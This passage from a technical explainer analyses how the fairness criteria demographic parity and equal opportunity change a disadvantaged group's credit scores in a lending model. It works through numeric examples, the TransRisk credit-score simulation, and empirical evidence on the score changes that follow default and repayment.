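If the bank raises group A's selection rate by ε, the true positive rate there rises by ε × w_A(c_A). To raise the true positive rate by a small amount δ, the bank therefore has to lend to a further share δ/w_A(c_A) of the group, and each new borrower has utility u(c_A). Since both groups' true positive rates must rise together, the bank stops where

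g_A u(c_A)/w_A(c_A) + g_B u(c_B)/w_B(c_B) = 0

Here c_B is the cut-off in group B at the selection rate G(β_A).

| Selection rate in A | c_A | c_B | Group A's term | Group B's term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 3 | 5 | −0.032 | 0.585 | 0.554 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 2 | 4 | −0.201 | 0.458 | 0.257 |
| 0.6 to 0.78 | 1 | 4 | −0.604 | 0.458 | −0.146 |

Group B's cut-off drops from 5 to 4 almost exactly when group A's rate passes 0.3. For score 1 in group A, for instance, w_A = 0.40/0.604 = 0.662, and the term is 0.2 × (−2)/0.662 = −0.604. The sum changes sign at β_A = 0.6, so the bank lends to 60 per cent of group A and 68.4 per cent of group B. It accepts everyone in group A with a score of 2 or more. In group B, it accepts everyone with a score of 5 and a randomly chosen 71 per cent of those with a score of 4.

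Why does the bank stop at 0.6 here, when it goes on to 0.8 under demographic parity? Substituting the definition of w into group A's term gives

g_A u(c_A)/w_A(c_A) = g_A ρ̄_A × u(c_A)/ρ(c_A)

The ratio u/ρ is the bank's utility per additional repayer. People with score 1 repay 40 per cent of the time, so the bank makes 2.5 loans on average for each repayer and loses 2.5 × 2 = 5 units. A repayer in group B with score 4 brings in 0.6/0.92 = 0.65 units. Demographic parity depends on how many loans the bank makes, not how many are repaid, and each loan at score 1 loses only 2 units. The bank therefore loses much less when it uses low scorers to meet a demographic-parity requirement than when it uses them to meet an equal-opportunity requirement.

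The factor g_A ρ̄_A is the share of the whole population that belongs to group A and would repay. It is 12.1 per cent, against 70.2 per cent for group B. Group A makes up 20 per cent of the population but only 15 per cent of the would-be repayers, and equal opportunity weights it by the smaller figure. This criterion also pulls toward the rate that suits the bank in group B, but in the example the high cost of each extra repayer at score 1 outweighs that pull.

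### When threshold policies are optimal

All three conditions assume that the bank uses threshold policies. Liu and colleagues prove that this restriction does not lower the utility the bank can achieve under maximum utility or demographic parity if u(x) strictly increases with the score.

Equal opportunity needs a further condition, which is that u(x)/ρ(x) also rises with the score. To see why, suppose the bank moves loans from score x to a higher score x′ without changing the true positive rate. It must keep the number of repayers constant, so for a small ε it withdraws ε/ρ(x) loans at the lower score and makes ε/ρ(x′) at the higher one. Its utility changes by

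ε × [u(x′)/ρ(x′) − u(x)/ρ(x)]

The exchange pays only if u/ρ is larger at the higher score. In the example, u/ρ rises from −5 at score 1 to 0.83 at score 5. It rises whenever the bank makes a fixed profit on repayment and a fixed loss on default, because then

u(x)/ρ(x) = (u₊ − u₋) + u₋/ρ(x)

and the negative term u₋/ρ(x) gets closer to zero as ρ(x) grows.

The condition can fail if the profit varies with the score. Suppose competition forces the bank to charge its safest customers less interest, so that u(5) is 0.61 instead of 0.8. The utility still rises with the score, but utility per repayer is now slightly lower at score 5 (0.64) than at score 4 (0.65). Under equal opportunity, the bank would therefore reach the required true positive rate by lending to everyone in group B with score 4 and turning away more than a quarter of those with score 5, the most creditworthy people in the group.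 An outcome curve for threshold policies would not describe this policy.

Hardt and colleagues had already shown how to find the equal-opportunity optimum by searching over the true positive rate. The bank's loss is a convex function of that rate, so its minimum falls at one rate or across one unbroken range of rates. A search can compare the loss at two trial rates, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat. When scores vary continuously, the solution is one cut-off per group with no lottery. Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the score is the best possible estimate of each person's chance of success, the optimal policy needs no information beyond the score and the group. With a less accurate score, the additional loss grows at most in proportion to the score's error.

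Total utility, the selection rate and the true positive rate are all weighted sums of the selection probabilities τ(x), so the bank's choice is a linear program, which is also how Garg and colleagues treat it. Liu and colleagues point out that their derivation holds for any criterion that equates such a weighted sum across the groups, provided that the weight w(x) is positive and u(x)/w(x) rises with the score. This includes equal selection rates among people who would default, where the weights are proportional to 1 − ρ(x), but not equal repayment rates among borrowers, because the number of borrowers in the denominator depends on the policy.

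### Soft constraints

An institution may be unable to meet a criterion exactly, or a regulator may tolerate a small gap. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a bank that pays a penalty for the gap instead of having to close it:

maximise U − λ × |gap|

The gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates or true positive rates, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0, the bank follows the maximum-utility rule. As λ grows, the gap never widens, and group A's rate moves only toward its value under the exact constraint.

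For a penalty on unequal selection rates, the conditions for the two groups separate as long as a gap remains. Lending to one more person in group A now earns the bank a reduction in the penalty as well as u(c_A), and in group B it adds to the penalty:

g_A u(c_A) + λ = 0 and g_B u(c_B) − λ = 0

In the example, the bank starts lending to people with score 3 in group A once λ exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, to those with score 2 once it exceeds 0.2, and to those with score 1 once it exceeds 0.4. In group B, it would stop lending to people with score 4 only if λ exceeded 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but the gap closes before λ gets that high. For a penalty on unequal true positive rates, the same conditions hold with each utility divided by w.

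| Selection rates in A and B | λ if the penalty is on selection rates | λ if the penalty is on true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | below 0.04 | below 0.032 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.04 to 0.2 | 0.032 to 0.201 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.201 to 0.458 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | above 0.4 | – |
| 0.6 and 0.684 | – | above 0.458 |

The last two rows are the solutions under the exact constraints, which the bank reaches at a finite penalty. It would not reach them if the penalty were λ times the square of the gap, because the last bit of the gap would add almost nothing to the penalty. The gap in selection rates would be 0.2/λ for any λ above 1, so it would shrink toward zero as λ grew but never reach it.

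The penalty can also be expressed as a change in the chance of repayment that the bank requires. Without a penalty, it requires 80 per cent from everybody. With a penalty on unequal selection rates, solving the two conditions for ρ gives

required chance in A = 0.8 − λ/(5g_A) = 0.8 − λ

required chance in B = 0.8 + λ/(5g_B) = 0.8 + λ/4

Each shift is inversely proportional to the group's population share, so the requirement for group A falls four times as fast as the requirement for group B rises. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the corresponding formula for a classifier that gives both kinds of error equal weight, where the unconstrained cut-off is one-half. Under equal opportunity, the penalty multiplies the required chance by a factor instead of being added or subtracted. *The cost of fairness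 in classification* (2017) draws the same distinction between additive and multiplicative corrections. It also covers decision-makers who can only estimate which group a person belongs to, in which case the correction depends on how likely the person is to belong to the protected group.

A regulator is more likely to name an acceptable gap than a value of λ. Sharma and colleagues prove that values of λ within a bounded range produce every optimal compromise between accuracy and equality, so they can find the λ for a given gap by repeatedly halving the range. With only five scores, one value of λ can correspond to many gaps. At λ = 0.4 in the example, the bank is indifferent between all rates from 0.6 to 0.8 in group A, so a regulator who wanted a gap of exactly 0.1 would have to specify the rate directly.

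Some tolerances are ratios. Hardt and colleagues mention the "80 per cent rule" from the legal literature, which allows one group's selection rate to be as low as four-fifths of the other's. Under that rule, the bank in the example would keep lending to 80 per cent of group B and lend to 64 per cent of group A.

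## When each criterion helps or harms the group

When group A makes up 20 per cent of the population, both fairness criteria leave it worse off than profit maximisation does. Its average changes by +9.9 points under equal opportunity and −2.1 under demographic parity, compared with +12.3 under maximum utility, the profit-maximising rule. The order differs for other populations. Liu and colleagues proved several results about when each rule helps or harms the group, and most of them can be seen in this example by varying group A's share of the population.

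### When maximum utility is safe

The maximum-utility rule never causes active harm if the bank is more cautious than the borrower's interest requires. Formally, the condition is

u(x) > 0 implies Δ(x) > 0

Anyone who is profitable for the bank on average must also gain from the loan on average. When gains and losses are fixed sums, this holds if the bank's ratio of loss to profit is at least as high as the borrower's ratio of penalty to gain. In the example, the bank's ratio is 4 and the borrower's is 2.

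Under the maximum-utility rule, the bank lends only to people with u(x) above zero, so every borrower has a positive Δ(x), and Δμ is a sum of positive terms. This holds for any score distribution, so the guarantee covers both groups.

A utility-maximizing bank that lends only to people who gain on average has a selection rate no higher than the rate at the peak of the outcome curve. A fairness criterion can therefore improve group A's average outcome only by raising the group's selection rate above the maximum-utility rate, and any reduction below that rate lowers the average.

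The guarantee applies to the group's average, not to each person. Under the maximum-utility rule, 1.2 per cent of group A borrow, default and lose 150 points each.

If the condition fails, active harm is possible but not certain. Suppose that collateral reduces the bank's loss on a default from 4 units to 1. The bank then breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of repayment and lends to everyone with a score of 2 or more. It profits from lending to people with score 2, who lose 15 points on average, but the group's average still rises by 9.9 points. If the loss falls to half a unit, lending to people with score 1 is also profitable (0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.1). The bank then lends to the whole group, and the group's average falls by 14.1 points.

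### Relative improvement at some population shares

Either fairness criterion can raise group A's average above its level under maximum utility. Liu and colleagues give two conditions under which demographic parity does this for a range of population shares. Group A's outcome curve must have a region of relative improvement, which group D in the earlier example lacked, and an unconstrained bank must select a larger share of group B than of group A.

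As group A's population share grows, the common selection rate moves toward the rate the bank prefers for group A, falling from 0.8 to 0.2 in the example. It passes through the region of relative improvement, which extends from 0.2 to 0.44. It cannot skip this region because the peak of the outcome curve lies at a boundary between two scores. Beyond the peak, the next borrower in group A has score 2 instead of 3, and the bank's loss on each extra loan rises from 0.2 to 1. The bank therefore chooses exactly the peak rate for a range of population shares.

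The limits of these ranges follow from the bank's marginal condition. Let c_A and c_B be the scores of the next borrowers in each group at a selection rate β, where the next loan would lose money in group A and make money in group B. The bank goes beyond β if

g_A < u(c_B) / (u(c_B) − u(c_A))

Between selection rates of 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, the next borrower has a score of 2 in group A and 4 in group B, so the limit on group A's share of the population is 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 0.375. If the share is smaller than that, the bank raises the common rate to at least 0.6.

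The same formula applies to equal opportunity with two changes. Each u(c) becomes ρ̄ × u(c)/ρ(c), where ρ̄ is the average chance of repayment in the group concerned, and c_B becomes the score of the next borrower at group B's matching rate, G(β). The table shows the results for both criteria. Under maximum utility, the rate is 0.2 and Δμ is 12.3 at every population share.

| Group A's share of the population | Rate in A, demographic parity | Δμ, demographic parity | Rate in A, equal opportunity | Δμ, equal opportunity |
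|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.159 | 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.783 | −1.1 |
| 0.159 to 0.231 | 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.231 to 0.363 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.363 to 0.375 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.375 to 0.444 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.444 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| 0.8 to 0.822 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| above 0.822 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 12.3 |

Demographic parity brings relative improvement when group A makes up between 37.5 and 80 per cent of the population, and equal opportunity does so between 36.3 and 82.2 per cent. Neither criterion helps group A if it is a small minority.

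Equal opportunity also needs a condition of its own. Within the region of relative improvement, there must be selection rates for group A whose matching rates in group B are below the rate the bank would choose for B alone. Otherwise the bank has no profitable customers left in group B to pay for more loans in group A. (The appendix proof of this result has one inequality the wrong way round. The bank exceeds a given rate when group A's share is below the limit, as the main theorem implies, and not when it is above.)

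"Relative improvement" describes group A only, and group A's outcome curve does not show what group B loses. If the two groups are equally large, the bank meets demographic parity by lending to 30 per cent of each. Group A's average then rises by 14.4 points instead of 12.3, but group B's selection rate falls from 80 to 30 per cent, and its average rises by only 19.8 points instead of 49.2. When group A makes up more than 80 per cent of the population, the bank meets parity by cutting group B's rate to 20 per cent, so group B loses even more and group A gains nothing.

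Valdrighi and colleagues compare criteria that shrink the gap between groups, such as demographic parity, with a "Rawlsian" criterion, which minimises the burden on whichever group is worse off. They prove that giving more weight to the Rawlsian criterion never lowers either group's selection rate, while giving more weight to closing the gap can lower the rate for the better-off group.

A slight move toward fairness doesn't necessarily lower the disadvantaged group's scores, because the first additional borrowers may gain from a loan on average, like those with a score of 3 in the example.

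Partial enforcement can do better than full enforcement. When group A makes up 20 per cent of the population, a penalty of λ between 0.04 and 0.2 on unequal selection rates leads the bank to lend to 30 per cent of the group. This raises the group's average by 14.4 points, the maximum possible, although the selection rates still differ by 50 percentage points. Under the 80 per cent rule, the bank lends to 64 per cent of group A and the group's average rises by 7.5 points, while exact parity lowers the average by 2.1 points.

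### Too many loans when the group is small

Demographic parity harms group A if it makes the bank select too many of the group's members. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any selection rate β between the rates the bank would choose for the two groups separately, group A's rate under demographic parity is higher than β if the group's share of the population is small enough. Group A suffers relative harm when β is the matching rate β̄, and active harm when β is the harm threshold β0.

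Active harm therefore requires group B's maximum-utility rate (0.8 in the example) to be above group A's harm threshold (0.765). Group A's average would then fall if the bank selected it at group B's rate, which is nearly what happens under demographic parity when group A is very small. In the example, active harm occurs when group A's population share is below 0.231, and relative harm without active harm occurs between 0.231 and 0.375.

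If group B's maximum-utility rate is below β̄, demographic parity cannot lead to too many loans, whatever the groups' relative sizes, because the common rate is never above the higher of the two separate rates. A regulator worried about over-lending could therefore start by comparing group B's rate with β̄.

Equal opportunity can also cause active harm, but only if group B's true positive rate under maximum utility is higher than group A's true positive rate at the harm threshold. The example barely meets this condition, with 85.6 per cent against 84.4 per cent. If group A makes up less than 15.9 per cent of the population, the bank lends to 78.3 per cent of group A, and the group's average falls by 1.1 points. If group B's true positive rate were two percentage points lower, equal opportunity could not cause active harm at any population share.

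Under both criteria, the harm in the example comes from loans to people with scores 1 and 2. Jabbari and Wang call such people "unprofitable and degrading", because lending to them loses the bank money and lowers their expected scores. The bank makes these loans only because the criterion would otherwise require it to give up profitable loans in group B.

If the bank were forbidden to make loans that lower a group's expected outcome, group A's selection rate could not exceed 0.3, and under demographic parity neither could group B's. Group A would reach the peak of its curve, but the bank's profit would be about a third lower than under demographic parity without the ban. Jabbari and Wang study this kind of ban combined with a different fairness criterion, which limits the gap between the groups' average scores after one round of lending. They prove that as the permitted gap approaches zero,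 compliance can cost the bank almost all of its profit, even if the two groups start with nearly identical score distributions.

### How equal opportunity can avoid active harm

At population shares between 0.159 and 0.231, demographic parity lowers group A's average in the example while equal opportunity raises it. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which there must be a range of shares with this pattern:

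- Group A's score distribution is the same as group B's, except that every score is lower by a fixed amount.
- The chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the score.
- The harm threshold is higher than the share of group A that scores above the group's own average.

The last condition means that lending to everyone in group A with an above-average score would raise the group's average. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic, because otherwise the group's scores would be so low that even loans to its higher-scoring half would do harm on balance. As in the previous result, the bank's preferred rate for group B must also exceed group A's harm threshold, or demographic parity would not cause active harm.

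Under these conditions, equal opportunity also raises group A's average at every population share at which demographic parity does.

Part of the reason is that low scorers often default, as in the running example, so the bank loses more by using them to meet an equal-opportunity requirement than a demographic-parity one.

A second effect can also make the bank stop lending sooner under equal opportunity. The criterion requires a higher selection rate in group B than in group A, so the bank has already lent to more of group B's best customers, and those who remain may be less profitable. When one group's distribution is a shifted copy of the other's, both effects hold at the harm threshold, so the bank always stops sooner under equal opportunity.

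The groups in the running example are not shifted copies of each other, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the theorem, "improvement" means only that the group's average rises, and it may rise by less than under maximum utility. When group A makes up 20 per cent of the population, equal opportunity avoids active harm but still causes relative harm, since 9.9 is less than 12.3.

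### When equal opportunity selects too few

If the bank would select a larger share of group B than of group A under maximum utility, switching to demographic parity never lowers group A's selection rate. Liu and colleagues prove that switching to equal opportunity can lower it if, under maximum utility, group A has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate.

This happens when group A is sharply divided between very good and very poor risks. Keep the bank, the repayment chances and the 20 per cent population share from the running example, but change the distributions:

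| Score x | Chance of repayment ρ(x) | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |

Under maximum utility, the bank lends to everyone with a score of 4 or 5, which is 30 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. It lends to 0.288/0.568 = 50.7 per cent of the people in group A who would repay, but to only 0.376/0.832 = 45.2 per cent of the people in group B who would repay, because more than half of them have a score of 3 and the bank turns them away.

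To equalise the true positive rates, the bank can either lend at a loss to some people with score 3 in group B or refuse some people with score 5 in group A. Refusing costs the bank less because group A is small. The bank cuts group A's selection rate from 0.30 to 0.452 × 0.568/0.96 = 0.267, and the group's average rises by 17.6 points instead of 19.8. In a population of 1,000, the bank turns away six or seven people in group A who each have a 96 per cent chance of repaying, and it makes no additional loans to group B.

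This outcome depends on group A's size. Each refusal costs the bank 0.8 units, so if the group made up more than 31.6 per cent of the population, the bank would instead lend to more people with score 3 in group B and leave group A's rate at 0.30. If scores varied smoothly, group A's rate would fall whatever its share of the population, because the bank earns almost nothing from the last borrowers it accepts under maximum utility.

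A result from Valdrighi and colleagues helps to explain the reversal. They prove that putting more weight on closing the gap between two groups on a measure never lowers the selection rate of the group that is worse off on it. In their variant of equal opportunity, the measure is the share of a group that the bank refuses even though they would repay. That share is 28 per cent in group A and 45.6 per cent in group B, so group B is disadvantaged by this measure, even though its scores are higher on average and the bank lends to more of its members.

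The reversal can occur even when group A does not have more people than group B at the very top of the scale. Liu and colleagues show this with an example in which group B has at least as large a share of people above every possible cut-off. In one version, 80 per cent of group A has score 5 and 20 per cent has score 1, while 90 per cent of group B has score 5 and 10 per cent has score 3. The chance of success is proportional to the score, and the bank breaks even at score 4. Under maximum utility, the true positive rate is still higher in group A (95.2 per cent) than in group B (93.8 per cent).

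### No general ranking, and no measure of frequency

In the shorter version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that demographic parity can cause harm where equal opportunity brings improvement, and that the reverse can also happen. The running example shows the first pattern. Moving 10 per cent of group A from score 1 to score 3, with everything else unchanged, produces the reverse.

| Group A's distribution | Rule | Selection rate in A | Mean change Δμ |
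|---|---|---|---|
| 30% score 5, 70% score 1 | Maximum utility | 0.30 | 19.8 |
| | Equal opportunity | 0.267 | 17.6 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.40 | 13.8 |
| 30% score 5, 10% score 3, 60% score 1 | Maximum utility | 0.30 | 19.8 |
| | Equal opportunity | 0.284 | 18.8 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.40 | 21.9 |

Demographic parity leads the bank to lend to another 10 per cent of group A in both cases. These borrowers have score 1 before the change and lose an average of 60 points each. After the change, they have score 3 and gain an average of 21, so demographic parity becomes the best of the three rules for the group. Equal opportunity causes relative harm in both cases because the bank selects too few members of group A.

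These examples show that none of the three rules is always best for the disadvantaged group, and that a fairness criterion can leave the group worse off than profit maximisation would.

The theorems cannot show how common each case is. Most of them establish that a suitable population share exists, but the range of such shares may be very narrow. In the running example, equal opportunity brings relative improvement while demographic parity causes relative harm only when group A makes up between 36.3 and 37.5 per cent of the population. The theorems also don't establish which score distributions are typical, so proving that a criterion can cause harm in many ways doesn't show that it usually does.

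To find out which case applies, a bank needs to estimate how likely people below its current cut-off are to repay, but its own repayment records do not cover them. In the last example, the effect of demographic parity on group A depends on whether the next tenth of the group has a 40 or a 76 per cent chance of repaying.

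## The credit-score simulation

A credit-reporting agency has repayment records on many people whom a given bank would refuse, because they borrow from other lenders. Liu and colleagues used such records to estimate where each rule would put black and white Americans on their groups' outcome curves.

### The data

The simulation uses TransRisk scores from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress, which range from 300 to 850. TransUnion, a US credit-reporting agency, calculates them to predict whether a person will fall seriously behind on at least one existing account. Liu and colleagues kept two groups, non-Hispanic white people and black people, and used national demographic data to set their population shares at 82 and 18 per cent. The black group corresponds to group A above.

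The sample contains 301,536 people, but the paper gives that figure as the number of scores. According to the Federal Reserve, about 20 per cent of them had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. The simulation therefore leaves out many people with little credit history.

The two distributions differ greatly. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) divides the same scores into ten classes and finds that white people are spread almost evenly across them, while almost half of black people are in the lowest two.

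Anyone who fell 90 days or more behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months counts as a defaulter. The Federal Reserve's own measure covers 18 months. It adds new collection-agency accounts and public-record items, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, a guide to a software library for fairness analysis.

The simulation treats a borrower's record across all accounts as the result of one new loan, which overstates the risk. At a score of 620, a borrower has an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting on any account, which gives an expected gain of 34.5 points. The chance of repaying a single new loan is roughly 98 per cent, which would give an expected gain of 70.5 points. Using repayment rates for single loans would therefore raise the outcome curve.

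The simulation also departs from the theory by using a separate repayment function for each group. On the scale from 0 to 100 in Responsibly's version of the data, 2.1 per cent of black people and 3.8 per cent of white people with a score of 2 avoided default. At a score of 98, the figures were 98.2 and 99.0 per cent. A bank that requires the same chance of repayment from everyone must therefore set a higher cut-off score for black borrowers, even under maximum utility. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores may contain errors that differ between the groups, and that correcting them would then restore a single repayment function, ρ(x).

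### What the assumed gains and losses imply

Liu and colleagues kept the score changes at +75 and −150 and ran the simulation for two banks, one that loses 4 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan and one that loses 10 times as much. If r is the ratio of loss to earnings, the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is r/(r + 1).

| Bank's loss-to-profit ratio | Bank's break-even chance | Borrower's break-even chance | Borrower's expected change at the bank's break-even point |
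|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | +30 points |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.67 | +55 points |

Both banks are stricter than they need to be to protect borrowers, so the maximum-utility rule cannot cause active harm at either ratio. Only the results for the two fairness criteria depend on the data.

The ratio also determines how many people the bank refuses even though a loan would raise their expected scores. At a ratio of 4, these are people with a repayment chance between 67 and 80 per cent. At a ratio of 10, the range extends to 91 per cent, and the refused applicants most likely to repay would gain almost 55 points on average, so a fairness criterion can do more good.

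### The results

At a ratio of 4, demographic parity pushes the black group's selection rate past the harm threshold, which lowers the group's average score. Equal opportunity and maximum utility both raise the average score by similar amounts, and equal opportunity's selection rate is much closer than demographic parity's to the peak of the group's outcome curve. For the white group, the bank's utility curve has almost the same shape under all three rules, and the fairness criteria mainly lower the bank's profit.

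At a ratio of 10, none of the three rules causes active harm. Liu and colleagues add that fairness criteria may work better for the minority group when the bank's unconstrained choice is far from what is best for borrowers.

The paper presents these results as graphs, with normalised outcome curves, and does not give the selection rates, the cut-offs or the average changes in points. It therefore shows that demographic parity lowers the average at a ratio of 4, but not whether the loss is small or large. Liu's public code repository, *delayedimpact*, contains the notebook that draws the figures.

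The five-score example shows how a stricter bank can prevent the harm. In the table, group A stays at 20 per cent of the population and only the bank's ratio changes.

| Rule | Rate in A, ratio 4 | Δμ, ratio 4 | Rate in A, ratio 10 | Δμ, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum utility | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Demographic parity | 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.3 | 14.4 |

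At the higher ratio, the bank loses 5.6 units instead of 2 on a loan to someone with score 1, and earns 0.12 instead of 0.6 on a loan to someone with score 4. The bank no longer finds it worthwhile to lend to low scorers in group A to keep its customers in group B. Instead, it meets demographic parity mainly by cutting group B's selection rate from 80 to 30 per cent, which lowers group B's average by as much as when the two groups are equally large.

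The groups' population shares also affect the results. Valdrighi and colleagues, who use the same data, put the black share at 12 per cent of the two groups combined, not 18. A smaller share pulls the common selection rate toward the one the bank prefers for the white group, which strengthens the finding of harm at a ratio of 4 and weakens the finding of no harm at a ratio of 10. The finding of no harm still holds in the five-score example, where setting group A's share to 12 per cent and the ratio to 10 gives a common rate of 0.4 and raises group A's average by 12.9 points.

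### Measurements and assumptions

The simulation combines observed data with values that Liu and colleagues chose.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Score distribution in each group | Measured in 2003 |
| Chance of repayment at each score | Measured, but for any account and not for a new loan |
| Population shares | National demographic data |
| Gain of 75 points and penalty of 150 | Assumed |
| Bank's loss-to-profit ratio of 4 or 10 | Assumed |
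| No change in score after a refusal | Assumed |

The lower ratio is close to the 4.5 implied by a prime lender's cut-off score of 620, but a lender that breaks even when 2 per cent of new loans default would have a ratio of 49.

The assumption about refusals seems least troublesome for credit scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected application can lower a score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default.

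### How far a default lowers a score

*Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, provides a check on the 150-point penalty. It estimates how much scores changed between 2016 and 2019 after a borrower first fell at least 90 days behind on a student loan.

| Score before the delinquency | Average change |
|---|---|
| Below 620 | −87 |
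| 620 to 659 | −143 |
| 660 to 759 | −165 |
| 760 or higher | −171 |

A penalty of 150 points is about right for borrowers with scores above 620 but much too large for those below. The New York Fed's figures for early 2025 show the same pattern. The average fall across all newly delinquent borrowers was only about 105 points, because more than half of them started below 620. TransUnion found an average fall of 63 points for serious delinquencies on federal student loans in early 2025 (reported in Bankrate, 2025).

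FICO, which produces the most widely used American credit scores, has simulated the effect of a late payment on individual credit profiles. In myFICO's *How Credit Actions Impact FICO® Scores*, a payment 90 days late lowers a score of 607 by 27 to 47 points and a score of 793 by 113 to 133 points. FICO explains that a low score already reflects earlier missed payments, so another one adds less information about risk.

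These figures come from different scoring formulas and mostly from student loans, so they cannot give an exact replacement for the 150 points. But in all of them, the penalty is smaller for people with low scores. The simulation uses one penalty for everyone, so it probably exaggerates the damage from defaults among the additional low scorers who get loans under demographic parity.

### How far a repaid loan raises a score

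The gain of 75 points has less support. The closest evidence is a randomised trial funded by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and described in its *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020). Researchers offered a $600 loan to 1,531 members of a credit union in the Midwest. Those who had a credit score averaged 560, and nearly 90 per cent of the participants were African American. One group could open the loan at once, while the other was told to complete a short course first. Borrowers made twelve monthly payments, and the lender released the principal to them as they paid.

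The average effect on credit scores was close to zero. Scores fell by about 3 points among participants who already had debts and were offered the loan immediately. Opening the loan raised scores by about 60 points more for people without existing debt than for people with it. Thirty-nine per cent of borrowers made at least one late payment.

The trial measured the average effect of a loan, which corresponds to Δ(x), not to the gain from repayment alone. Its result is still hard to reconcile with a gain of 75 points. If the 61 per cent who always paid on time had gained that much, the others would have had to lose about 117 points each to bring the average to zero. That loss seems too large, because the lender closed accounts before it could report a payment as more than 30 days late. But some borrowers also fell behind on other debts, which would have lowered their scores further.

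A new loan can lower a score at first. In myFICO's simulation, a $5,000 personal loan moves a score of 607 to between 590 and 610, and a score of 793 to between 770 and 790. FICO expects any drop to shrink as the borrower shows that they can manage the debt. Using data from a British high-cost lender, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2023), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, found that taking one of its loans lowered applicants' credit scores and reduced their later access to bank credit, although it did not affect how well they repaid later debts. Applicants whom lenders already regarded as high-risk were not affected in this way.

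Credit scores can rise by about 75 points for reasons other than repayment. When the US government paused student loan payments in 2020 and marked delinquent loans as current, the median score of the affected borrowers rose by 74 points within a year, from 501 to 575, according to Liberty Street Economics. That rise came mainly from removing a bad mark rather than adding a record of repayment.

### How much the score changes matter

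Changing the assumed gain and penalty can reverse the conclusion about demographic parity. Suppose scores 1 and 2 in the five-score example stand for credit scores below 620, so the measured penalty of 87 points applies to them. The bank's ratio is again 4, and group A makes up 20 per cent of the population. The bank makes the same loans as before because its profit does not depend on how borrowers' scores change.

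| Gain and penalty at scores 1 and 2 | Δμ, maximum utility | Δμ, equal opportunity | Δμ, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +75 and −150 | 12.3 | 9.9 | −2.1 |
| +75 and −87 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| +20 and −87 | 12.3 | 7.6 | −1.3 |

With the smaller penalty and the original gain, both fairness criteria help group A more than maximum utility does. If the gain for low scorers is only 20 points, demographic parity again causes active harm. The change occurs at a gain of about 25 points. The result therefore depends on how much a repaid loan raises a low score, for which the evidence is weakest.

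The same uncertainty affects the simulation's finding at a ratio of 4. A smaller penalty for low scorers would raise the right-hand part of the black group's outcome curve, and a smaller gain would lower it. Without knowing the original loss in points, it is impossible to tell how large a correction would reverse its sign.

### Later uses of the same data

Several later studies reuse the 2003 scores with different assumptions. The default settings in WhyNot are the original gain of 75, penalty of 150 and ratio of 4.

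In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a borrower moves up one of ten score classes after repaying and down one after defaulting. Because the gain and penalty are equal, the repayment probability at which a borrower's expected score change is zero falls from two-thirds to one-half. In the five-score example, this change alone would make demographic parity better for group A than maximum utility, with an average rise of 0.25 classes under demographic parity and 0.18 under maximum utility.

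Valdrighi and colleagues tried three ratios of the score gain after repayment to the score penalty after default. They compared policies that give different weights to fairness, using the scores that result from each policy's own decisions. When the bank's costs came only from the loans it made, policies with a small weight on fairness were poor compromises, because a larger weight would have made the policy fairer or better for the bank without making it worse in the other respect. The more repayment raised scores relative to how much default lowered them, the larger the weight needed to avoid such a compromise. They measured fairness by how often the bank refuses each group, so the result does not establish that the black group's average score would rise.

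*FairSense* (2025) uses the data to simulate repeated rounds of lending. All these studies use the same 2003 sample of borrowers, so they test the original simulation's assumptions but cannot show whether its results hold for today's borrowers.

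## Maximising the group's outcome within a profit limit

Demographic parity and equal opportunity change group A's average score only indirectly, through the selection rates they require. Liu and colleagues also describe a bank that aims at the average itself. It raises group A's mean change as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of profit:

maximise Δμ_A subject to U_max − U ≤ δ

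U_max is total utility under the maximum-utility rule, and δ is the bank's budget for helping group A.

### How far the budget goes

A loss in group B would use up part of the budget without helping group A, so the bank keeps lending to B at the most profitable rate. In group A, each step above the maximum-utility rate costs the bank at least as much as the step before, because the next borrower in the queue is never a better risk. The budget therefore allows every rate up to some limit, β_max. Since the outcome curve rises until β\* and then falls, the bank does best to go to the peak if it can afford to, and otherwise as far as the budget allows:

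β_A = min(β\*, β_max)

As under the other rules, the bank uses a threshold policy at that rate.

In the running example, a loan to someone with score 3 costs the bank 0.2 units on average. A tenth of group A has this score, and group A is a fifth of the population, so lending to everyone in group A with score 3 costs 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.004 units per member of the population.

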